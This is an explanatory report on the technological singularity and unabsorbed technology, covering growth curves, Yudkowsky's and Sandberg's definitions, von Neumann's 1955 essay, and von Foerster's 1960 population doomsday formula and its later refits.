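# The technological singularity and the alternative of technology that society cannot absorb

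## What is meant by a singularity and by absorbing a technology

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. Most versions of the idea tie that point to machines more intelligent than people. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word about technology in the 1950s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematics teacher and science fiction writer, gave it the sense most people now know, in which superhuman minds take over the work of progress and people can no longer foresee what follows. He also mentioned in passing an alternative in which there are no superhuman minds and we get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

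That aside raises a separate question of how quickly firms, courts and ordinary people can absorb new technology. The ten accounts below run roughly by date, from von Neumann to the AI debates of 2026. The exception is the sociologist William Ogburn's work of the 1920s, which appears next to the futurist Alvin Toffler's of 1970 because both men wrote about societies that adjust too slowly. For each account, the report gives the argument, the evidence and how it has held up since, and it ends with a comparison of all ten.

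### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows without limit as x shrinks toward 0, and it has no value at x = 0.

In physics, "singularity" is a term from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in another basic physical structure. A typical black hole has one at its centre. Nothing can leave a black hole, not even light, so nobody outside can see past its edge, the event horizon. This edge, rather than the singularity, hides the interior. Writers on technology tend to conflate the two, and often use "singularity" to mean a boundary that nobody can see past.

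In the slides of a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he drew on both mathematics and physics for the term "singularity". From mathematics he took the idea of a place where some regularity disappears, though nothing there has to become infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Some people still object that a singularity is impossible because nothing real is infinite. This objection does not apply to Vinge's meaning, but it does apply to some other people's formulas.

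### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, like money at fixed interest. Logistic growth starts almost exponentially, then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

All three quantities in the table start at 1. The exponential one doubles every 10 years. The logistic one has the same underlying growth rate but a ceiling of 10. The hyperbolic one takes 10 years to double the first time, 5 the second, 2.5 the third, and so on.

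| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.1 | no value |
| 100 | 1,024 | 9.9 | meaningless |

The last column comes from adding up the doubling times. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never passes 20, because each new term covers only half the remaining distance, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The size in year t is 20 ÷ (20 − t), and the growth rate is 5% a year when the size is 1, 10% when it is 2 and 20% when it is 4.

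People often say "exponential" when they mean explosive, but an exponential curve grows by the same percentage every decade and never becomes infinite, so it has no special date. Predicting a singularity at a particular date requires either a curve that grows faster than exponentially or an event that the curve does not include, such as the arrival of a superhuman machine. The three curves are also hard to tell apart early on. At year 10 their values are 2, 1.8 and 2, too close for ten years of imperfect measurements to show which one we were on.

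The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes one way doubling times could shrink, which he calls a speed explosion. Suppose that engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. Each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, and the series reaches its limit four years after the start. Chalmers distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, because a mind could get faster without becoming more intelligent.

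A more general rule lies behind such cases. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) reviews a growth equation in which knowledge, X, increases at the rate gX^φ. If the exponent φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, knowledge still grows, but by a falling percentage. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. With initial growth of 7% a year, that date is about 14 years away for φ = 2 and about 143 years away for φ = 1.1. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the most solid finding of his survey was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth.

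Nothing real becomes infinite. For year 21, the hyperbolic formula above gives −20, which makes no sense for a population or a stock of knowledge. Some economists conclude that nobody should use such equations. Sandberg replies that a formula can fit the present well and fail later, and that physicists kept Einstein's theory of gravity even though it contains singularities. I think this reply works. The infinity marks where the formula stops holding, because something it left out, such as a shortage of resources or the limits of human reproduction, has begun to matter. Von Foerster's 1960 formula, which reached infinity in November 2026, is an equation of this type.

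### Yudkowsky's three schools

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, distinguished three meanings in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each, he gave a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

The first is accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view.

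Another meaning of "singularity" is a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" and credits to Vinge. In this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and the future will differ in kind once technology improves on those brains. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future, because you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you could predict where it would move, you could play as well as it does.

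The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can help produce technology that raises it further. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until minds far beyond ours exist. If the average were below one, the process would die out. At an average of 0.9, for example, there would be about ten improvements in all, including the first.

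Any of the three can hold without the others. Human inventors could keep speeding up technology for centuries without building a mind better than their own, which would be accelerating change alone. A superhuman machine could appear and fail to improve itself further, and we might still be unable to predict its decisions. Such a machine could also arise without accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which machine intelligence starts far below ours, rises by the same amount each year, and eventually passes it. An intelligence explosion could follow a long period of slow progress and still leave a good deal predictable. A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can be very confident that Deep Blue will win. The strong form of the prediction horizon therefore seems overstated to me.

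The strong claims are the ones that conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of superhuman AI to make predictions about 2099. No such forecast is possible if the prediction horizon is absolute, and if the intelligence explosion is right, the forecast greatly underestimates the pace of progress, because the researchers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors. These two claims also conflict, since "superintelligence will arrive quickly and run up to the physical limits" is itself a prediction about what lies past the horizon.

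People were still mixing these meanings in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The heads of the payments company Stripe dated its start to January 1st, in a letter that the blog post *the silicon god delusion* quotes and mocks. They cited a bend in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms, so they meant accelerating change. Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said we were not in the singularity, because AI could not yet make itself smarter. They meant the intelligence explosion, so they and Stripe could both be right. Axios reported in August that AI was automating parts of AI research while humans still picked the goals and checked the results.

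### What Sandberg's list adds

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity", including Yudkowsky's three. Two of the other six closely resemble those three. "Self-improving technology" means that better tools speed up the making of better tools, without a superhuman mind. The "emergence of superintelligence" means the arrival of such a mind by any route, not necessarily through repeated self-improvement. A third, "infinite progress", takes the word "singularity" literally, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

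A singularity can also mean a "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells became parts of animals. In this sense, singularities may already have happened. The economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three modes of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. Each transition was quick by the standards of the mode before it.

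An "inflexion point" is the moment on a logistic curve when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, at about year 32 in the table's example. Yudkowsky had refused to count this as a school because it is a definition without an argument. Sandberg lists it because people use it. Under this definition, a singularity can already have happened. One attempt to fit a logistic curve to the history of physics put the inflexion point in 1925.

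Another meaning of singularity is the "complexity disaster", in which growth increases both rewards and instability. Sandberg's example is a model in which larger cities produce more per person, so they grow faster and faster until they run short of resources. Only a major innovation that lifts the limit can then save them from collapse, and the larger a city gets, the sooner it needs the next innovation. This meaning comes closest to the worry about absorption, because an innovation that arrived on time would still not help if nobody had learned to use it.

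Sandberg also asks whether a singularity is local (one machine or small group pulls ahead) or global (the whole economy changes), and whether it takes hours or centuries. Broad definitions don't specify scope or speed. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe a singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, a description that would also fit the adoption of farming.

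He is also wary of the evidence behind many of the curves. We know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, so lists of historical milestones tend to cluster near the present whatever the actual pace of change. People who expect a singularity are also more likely to look for a formula that has one. One such formula, for "mindsteps" in human thought, converges on 2053 and is based on five data points.

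### Absorption

Absorption is the process by which people and firms learn to use a technology well and adjust to its effects, including by changing laws and customs. It is more than diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to general use. A tool can be in general use while few people use it well and courts have not settled who is liable for its errors.

Absorption can be divided into three kinds, and a hypothetical hospital that buys a program for reading scans illustrates all of them. The first is use by firms and people. The doctors have to learn when the program is reliable, and the hospital has to decide who looks at a scan first and what to do with the time saved. Until then, the hospital gains little from the program it paid for. Axios describes the same work for AI in general, saying that companies must redesign how they operate and workers must decide when to trust systems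 that change faster than institutions can evaluate them.

The second kind is the adjustment of law and institutions. Someone has to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the maker pays for a missed tumour, and a regulator needs staff who can test the program. Even a well-run hospital cannot do this alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, was referring to this kind of adjustment when he warned, in a post quoted by Axios, that AI is moving faster than democratic government, the economy and the law were designed to "absorb".

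Psychological adjustment is the third. A radiologist who spent ten years learning to read scans has to work out what her skill is still useful for, and her patients have to get used to a diagnosis from a machine. In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects this on a much larger scale. He told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the singularity had begun, that science as a whole would speed up, and that this would "feel confusing and disorienting". This forecast would be hard to check, because researchers can count the firms that use a tool or the laws that mention it but have no comparably simple way to measure disorientation.

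A society can manage one kind of absorption and fail at another. It can also fall behind without a singularity, because exponential growth is enough to produce unabsorbed abundance, a widening gap between the technology available and the part that society has properly absorbed. Suppose that the available technology doubles every 10 years, the absorbed part doubles every 20, and the two start out equal. After 20 years society has absorbed half of what is available. After 100 years it has absorbed one part in 32, about 3%, even though the absorbed part has grown to 32 times its original size.

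The numbers are invented, and the key assumption, that absorption stays slower, may be wrong. A program that reads scans could come with another that reorganises the clinic and trains the staff, so the technology would speed up its own absorption. Courts, elections and people's habits look harder to speed up, though we would need evidence to know how much harder. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. Vinge's two futures, a local singularity and a glut of unused technology, could therefore coexist for a while at least.

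## Von Neumann in the 1950s: fast technology in a small and poorly organised world

John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician, worked on the atomic bomb, helped to design the modern computer and co-founded game theory, the mathematics of strategy. By 1955 he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, and Fortune magazine asked him to write for a series in which prominent Americans imagined the country in 1980. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, describes the series as cheerful except for von Neumann's contribution, in which he predicted a crisis.

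### Running out of room

Von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune in June 1955, begins with three things industry had supplied since the eighteenth century: more and cheaper energy, easier control of what people do, and faster communication. Each made the other two more effective, so large operations such as trade, migration and war could go faster.

Von Neumann argued that faster tools mostly did not shorten processes, because how long most processes take depends on human reaction times and habits, which don't change. People instead used the extra speed to operate over larger areas. A merchant who needs a week to think over a deal still needs a week after the telegraph arrives, but he can now trade on three continents instead of in one port. Some people in the AI debates of 2026 rely on a similar premise when they argue that institutions will not speed up along with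 research.

Von Neumann thought that this widening had kept industrial society safe. As long as countries could move into new territory and join into larger units, they could relieve the tensions that technology caused. He gave no measurements to support this history. The new territory was rarely empty, and much of the widening was colonial conquest, which relieved tensions in Europe but harmed the people who were conquered.

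The widening could not continue beyond the size of the Earth, and von Neumann believed that by 1955 it had nearly reached that limit. The world was now "undersized and underorganized". It was too small because the effects of a new weapon or industry could reach any point on it, and poorly organised because separate nations still governed it. Further acceleration, he wrote, could "no longer be absorbed as in the past", because there was no larger area left to expand into. People would have to develop new political forms instead, and he asked whether they could do so fast enough. Vinge wrote 38 years later of a "glut" of riches never absorbed, which suggests waste, whereas von Neumann expected danger.

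The problem first appeared in war. In the First World War, people said that the admiral in command of the British fleet could lose the empire in an afternoon, but navies changed slowly enough to be fairly safe from surprise inventions. By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia could take one without collapsing. Aircraft and nuclear weapons then made Russia vulnerable too. A minor invention or a feint could now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a shorter piece from the same period, von Neumann imagined an enemy with fifty possible tricks. Having an answer to each would not be enough, because the defender would need to use the right one almost at once.

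### The forecasts for 1980

Von Neumann expected reactors to compete with coal and oil on price, and thought that in a few decades energy might be as free as air. He also expected industry to turn some chemical elements into others on a large scale. By 1980 reactors produced about 11% of American electricity, and customers still paid for electricity by the unit. Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our "Fabulous Future"*, written fifty years after the series, lists failed predictions by other contributors, including atomic-powered transport and small atomic generators for houses.

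He was closer on automation. The big computers of the day had up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and made only a few errors a day or week. He correctly expected computers to move beyond calculation and accounting to running industrial processes and helping with planning.

His boldest forecast was deliberate control of the climate. The Earth's temperature depends on how much sunlight it keeps, and von Neumann thought that fairly small interventions could change that amount. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. He estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit. People could also spread a microscopic layer of coloured matter on polar ice, so that it would reflect less sunlight and melt, at a cost comparable to that of building a railway system. He expected such intervention within a few decades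 but warned that it was not obvious which regions would gain and which would suffer. According to Rough Type's *The utopia of global warming*, Life magazine was less careful and told its readers in 1955 that Greenland would grow bananas.

Nobody controls the climate in 2026. Von Neumann knew that the hard part was predicting what an intervention would do, and he thought science would soon manage it. A University of Houston essay on another forecast of the 1950s explains part of what went wrong. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to predict the weather by computer and found that tiny differences in the starting conditions change everything that follows, so nobody can measure the atmosphere well enough to forecast far ahead. This is a serious problem for steering a hurricane. It matters less for cooling the whole planet with dust, which depends on average sunlight, but it is still unclear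 who would gain and who would suffer from that cooling.

People did change the climate, though not on purpose. Fortune's modern introduction to von Neumann (1955) names climate change and the atomic bomb as the technical upheaval of his day. Von Neumann wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, but he used this as evidence that people could change the climate and did not list it among the dangers.

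### Why he rejected bans

Von Neumann thought that the more useful a technology could be, the more it could destabilise the world. The same knowledge of the atmosphere would serve both farmers and generals. For this reason he rejected the obvious remedy of banning the worst technologies and keeping the rest.

Von Neumann wrote that nobody can separate harmful technologies from useful ones, "the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried something similar when they kept military science secret, and the separation lasted perhaps five years. Secrecy can be useful even if it lasts only a few years, but a ban has to be permanent. Anyone who broke it would also gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. If an authority powerful and well run enough to do that existed, the world would already have solved its political problems. He considered culture the most important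 obstacle to a ban. People in industrial societies believe in invention, and he thought that only a catastrophe could change that. Even the Second World War had not done so, and the worst-hit regions had rebuilt their industry remarkably fast.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he noted that the revulsion against it after 1918 had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. This left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", for which people would need "patience, flexibility, intelligence". The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*, a review of a biography, objects, fairly, that he never explained what these qualities are or how they would produce the new political forms he called for. He had argued that nobody could supply a complete recipe in advance, because most first guesses about how technology will change politics turn out wrong.

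### Ulam's sentence about a singularity

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had known him for 25 years. It does not appear in the essay. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in "the mode of human life". These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

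Ulam did not present this as a direct quotation, say which of the two men had used the word "singularity", or date the conversation. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that the sentence was already in a draft that Ulam sent to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, with a warning that he had written the draft in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Later writers have treated the sentence as stronger evidence of what von Neumann said than it is. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, notes that Forbes printed it as von Neumann's own words from 1958, the year after he died.

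"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/x has a milder kind of singularity at 0, where its size grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function neither approaches a fixed value nor consistently grows in size. For example, e^(1/x), where e is about 2.718, equals about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except 0 within any distance of x = 0, however small. If the two men had this in mind, they meant a breakdown of all regular patterns rather than infinite growth. But they may have used "essential" as an ordinary adjective.

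### What von Neumann meant

Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds. Many later writers present von Neumann as the first prophet of superintelligence. Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, defines the singularity as the moment when machines surpass humans in everything and says that von Neumann foresaw it. But Skidelsky, an economic historian, takes several of his quotations from *The MANIAC*, Benjamín Labatut's novel about von Neumann, which is not reliable evidence of what von Neumann believed. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* attributes the phrase "event horizon" to him, but it appears in neither the essay nor Ulam's sentence.

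Both texts favour Vinge's reading. Ulam's sentence is about technology and human life, and just before it he reports von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science. In the 1955 essay, computers are tools that carry out "preplanned actions". In *Defense in Atomic War*, von Neumann estimated that computer capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, about a thousandfold in ten years, but then discussed how computers helped with ballistics. His main argument also depends on people remaining in charge, because fixed human reaction times turn extra speed into extra size. Machines that made the decisions would remove that limit.

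The best evidence for reading von Neumann as a prophet of the singularity comes from elsewhere. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, when he was looking for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could reproduce and possibly become more complex as they did so. His wife, Klári, remembered him coming home from Los Alamos one night in 1945 frightened about the bomb, then becoming even more agitated as he talked about the computers of the future. In a passage on Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*, the historian George Dyson concludes that the growing powers of machines worried von Neumann more than nuclear weapons did.

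Von Neumann therefore had some of the ingredients of an intelligence explosion years before Good described one. But nothing in this evidence connects them to the singularity in Ulam's sentence. That night, according to The Nation, he feared that people would fail to "keep pace with what they create", which is again a worry about absorption.

In *What the Singularity Actually Means*, Miessler argues that Ulam's sentence is about much more than faster technology, and that it came decades before anyone could have meant AI. Miessler is right about the size of the claim. In his own essay, von Neumann hoped that humanity would come through "after varying amounts of trouble", which is milder than an end to human affairs as we know them. But Miessler is wrong about the dates, because the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI took place in 1956, while von Neumann was still alive. Perhaps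 von Neumann meant that the affairs of a world divided into separate nations could not continue. That reading would fit both texts, but one second-hand sentence is too little to prove it.

### War, treaties and luck

By 1980 there had been no nuclear war, and the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other directly. In his essay, von Neumann had declined to predict whether war would come, although he thought the conditions he described would have led to war in any recent century. He had been gloomier in private. Ulam recalled that after 1945 von Neumann considered an almost immediate calamity extremely likely, and suspected that too much game theory had led him to see history as more rational than it is.

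Governments also adapted better than he had feared. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency direct line and, together with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A 1968 treaty aimed to limit the spread of the weapons, and by the early 2020s only nine countries had them. The United States did try a form of the climatic warfare he had predicted when it seeded clouds over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War. In 1977 governments agreed on a treaty against hostile uses of such techniques. They reached these agreements without the near-perfect world authority he had thought a ban would need.

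The treaties count only partly against von Neumann. They restrict what countries do with weapons and who owns them, while he had mainly argued that nobody could stop people from inventing things. Piecemeal agreements are also much like the small, correct decisions he recommended. Still, he seems to have underestimated how long an imperfect restriction could last.

The absence of a nuclear war does not show that the risk was small. If the chance of one had been 1% a year, the chance of getting from 1955 to 2026 without one would have been 0.99^71, or about 49%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. Seventy-one years without a nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure over the higher by a factor of only about two. They are much stronger evidence against a risk of 5% a year, which would have left about one chance in 38 of avoiding such a war. Skidelsky suggests that von Neumann could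 have defended his work by pointing to some seventy years in which deterrence held off nuclear war, but luck could also explain why there was none.

Von Neumann's own hope has a similar weakness. He wrote that humanity had faced such tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". But every surviving species has come through its earlier tests, so humanity's survival is weak evidence of such an ability. By his own account, none of those tests had involved technology that could affect the whole Earth.

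## Von Foerster's 1960 formula, which reached infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the journal Science published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and societies regulate themselves. The formula doesn't involve intelligent machines, but it belongs in the history of the singularity because economists later derived nearly the same equation from a theory of progress in which more people have more ideas and the ideas support more people.

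### Why cooperation might speed up growth

A population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Biologists often assume that the growth rate falls as a population grows, because its members compete for food and space. This assumption gives logistic growth, which roughly describes fruit flies in a milk bottle.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the human growth rate might rise with the population, because people can communicate. Animals that cannot coordinate play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one gains what another loses. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case all of humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may be better at making life safe, and so may grow faster.

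They assumed a growth rate of a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. Multiplying the rate by N gives the number of people added each year:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is the year, K combines the other constants and t₀ is the date when N becomes infinite. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rate, which quadruples the number of people added each year.

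The authors then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding figures that seemed to copy one another. The constants that fitted best gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The margin of error was 5.5 years on the date and 0.009 on the exponent, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the 2026 date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

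"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs the curve backwards. The formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first, solitary human 200 billion years ago. The paper notes that no astronomer thought the universe was that old.

### The joke and the proposal

The choice of day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies populations, explained this to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and pointed out that the error margin allows any date from 2021 to 2032. The birthday still agrees with the fitted value of 2026.87, which *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* notes corresponds to 13 November. A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so von Foerster and his co-authors could choose among a few dates, but they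 needed some luck for his birthday to be one of them.

Von Foerster and his co-authors were more serious about what would go wrong. They expected people to run out of room, whereas pessimists of the time expected them to run out of food. Population had stayed near their curve through several technological revolutions, so they thought technology had always kept up and would continue to do so for at least three more generations. They also assumed that a growing population could operate its new technology, so their model leaves out whether society can absorb it. "They will be squeezed to death," they wrote of their great-great-grandchildren. One day before doomsday, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each.

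Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a social version of a thermostat that would hold the population steady. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. They mentioned taxing larger families as one possible method. They also mentioned space travel, but said that unfortunately the travellers could not be given a permit to return to Earth.

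In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described von Foerster as warning of extinction "with earnest and scholarly equations". Later readers have found the paper less earnest. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing it with von Foerster, who wanted to show that it was hopeless to assume nothing would change, and that people should limit population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it. The paper's discussion of birth rates supports this reading.

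### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2016 | 17 | 7.5 |
| End of 2025 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the 1975 Science article "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's failure to about 1993.

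The formula requires the population's growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in 1977 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and then fell. Because the population was already above the curve, it stayed there for some twenty years after its growth rate dropped below the required one. In 1987, the totals alone would still have seemed to support the formula.

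Doubling times follow the same pattern. According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the population took more than 300 years to grow from half a billion to one billion, 121 years to reach two billion and 48 years to reach four billion, in 1974. The formula predicts four billion in 1980 and eight billion in 2004. The population actually reached eight billion in 2022, after another 48 years.

Hart reports that women had about five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, while births per thousand people fell from 32 to 16 a year. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but unfair to the paper, because von Foerster and his co-authors asked for almost exactly this change. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult and to need deliberate control. China did use coercion, but in most countries birth rates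 fell without deliberate control.

### Yakovenko's new fit

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) repeated von Foerster's analysis with population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period.

Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took about three thousand years to triple. At that pace there would be only 200 million people today. Growth then became faster than exponential. To describe it, Yakovenko took the logistic equation and changed a minus sign to a plus:

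dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/N_B)

Here T is 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million people. While the population is well below N_B, the second term in the brackets hardly matters and growth is nearly exponential. Far above N_B, that term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. This curve fits until about 1700 and becomes infinite in the year 3130. If the world population had stayed on this curve, it would now be about 800 million.

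Around 1700 the population moved to a much steeper curve. Yakovenko shows this by plotting 1/N, the inverse of the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The points from 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, near von Foerster's date. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This fits his explanation well, but two quantities that both rose sharply with industry would probably be correlated whatever the exact mechanism.

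After 2000 the points rise above the line. Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics for curves that approach a crossing and then turn away. In the simple hyperbola, 1/N is (2030 − t)/C, where C is 2.63 × 10¹¹. He replaces the numerator with √((2030 − t)² + 32²). Far from 2030, the 32 makes almost no difference. In 2030 only the 32 remains, so the population peaks at 2.63 × 10¹¹ ÷ 32, or about 8.2 billion, and never becomes infinite. The curve is symmetrical about 2030, so the population falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

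The peak comes from how Yakovenko rounds off the singularity, and other ways are possible. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a curve that rises fastest at the singular date and then levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects it because the yearly increase in population peaked decades before 2030. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) fit the last 12,000 years with a single equation that can produce exponential, logistic or doomsday growth, depending on which terms matter. Population could therefore follow quite different paths after a period of hyperbolic growth.

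The United Nations expects a much later peak, of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. Its demographers project births and deaths separately for each age group, so they account for the many young people who have yet to have children, which Yakovenko's curve does not. He points out that the UN has been moving its peak earlier, and allows that his own could be a decade or two late. But DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives a current population of around 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum. His curve also implies that the world is adding about 30 million people a year, when the real figure is around 70 million. He used World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's, but the difference is too small to explain these errors, so a peak in 2030 looks very unlikely.

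Yakovenko's more interesting suggestion is that the acceleration stopped because the process cannot run faster than the people in it. On a hyperbola, the time over which the population changes substantially equals the time left until the singularity. In 1730 that was 300 years, and by the late twentieth century it was shorter than a human life. The shortest growth time on his modified curve is 64 years. His suggestion resembles von Neumann's argument that human reaction times set the pace of most processes. But the 64 years is only one number that happens to be close to a lifespan, and his fit cannot separate this explanation from contraception, schooling or the cost of raising children.

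### The day itself

By the time the date arrived, many governments were worried about too few births. DeGeurin mentions South Korea, Japan and much of Western Europe, and notes that Donald Trump called himself the "fertilization president". Hart discussed the paper on BBC radio on 12 November and congratulated everyone on surviving the infinite population singularity. Science ran a retrospective by Javier Birchenall. Rocha praised it for recovering the paper's originality but thought it had missed the humour. Shendruk included the date in a collection of about 280 predicted doomsdays and argued that such predictions are mostly useful as records of what people feared at the time.

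That is a fair description of the title, but the equation had a longer life.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster never explained in detail how communication raises a population's growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) by combining two assumptions, which *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) sets out. The first is that more people have more ideas. Ideas do not wear out when copied, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population ten times larger improves its technology ten times as fast. The second comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought population rises until it uses up any gain in income. Better technology then produces more people rather than richer ones.

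Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. They also suggest that the equation failed because the second assumption stopped holding once people used higher incomes to live better and have smaller families.

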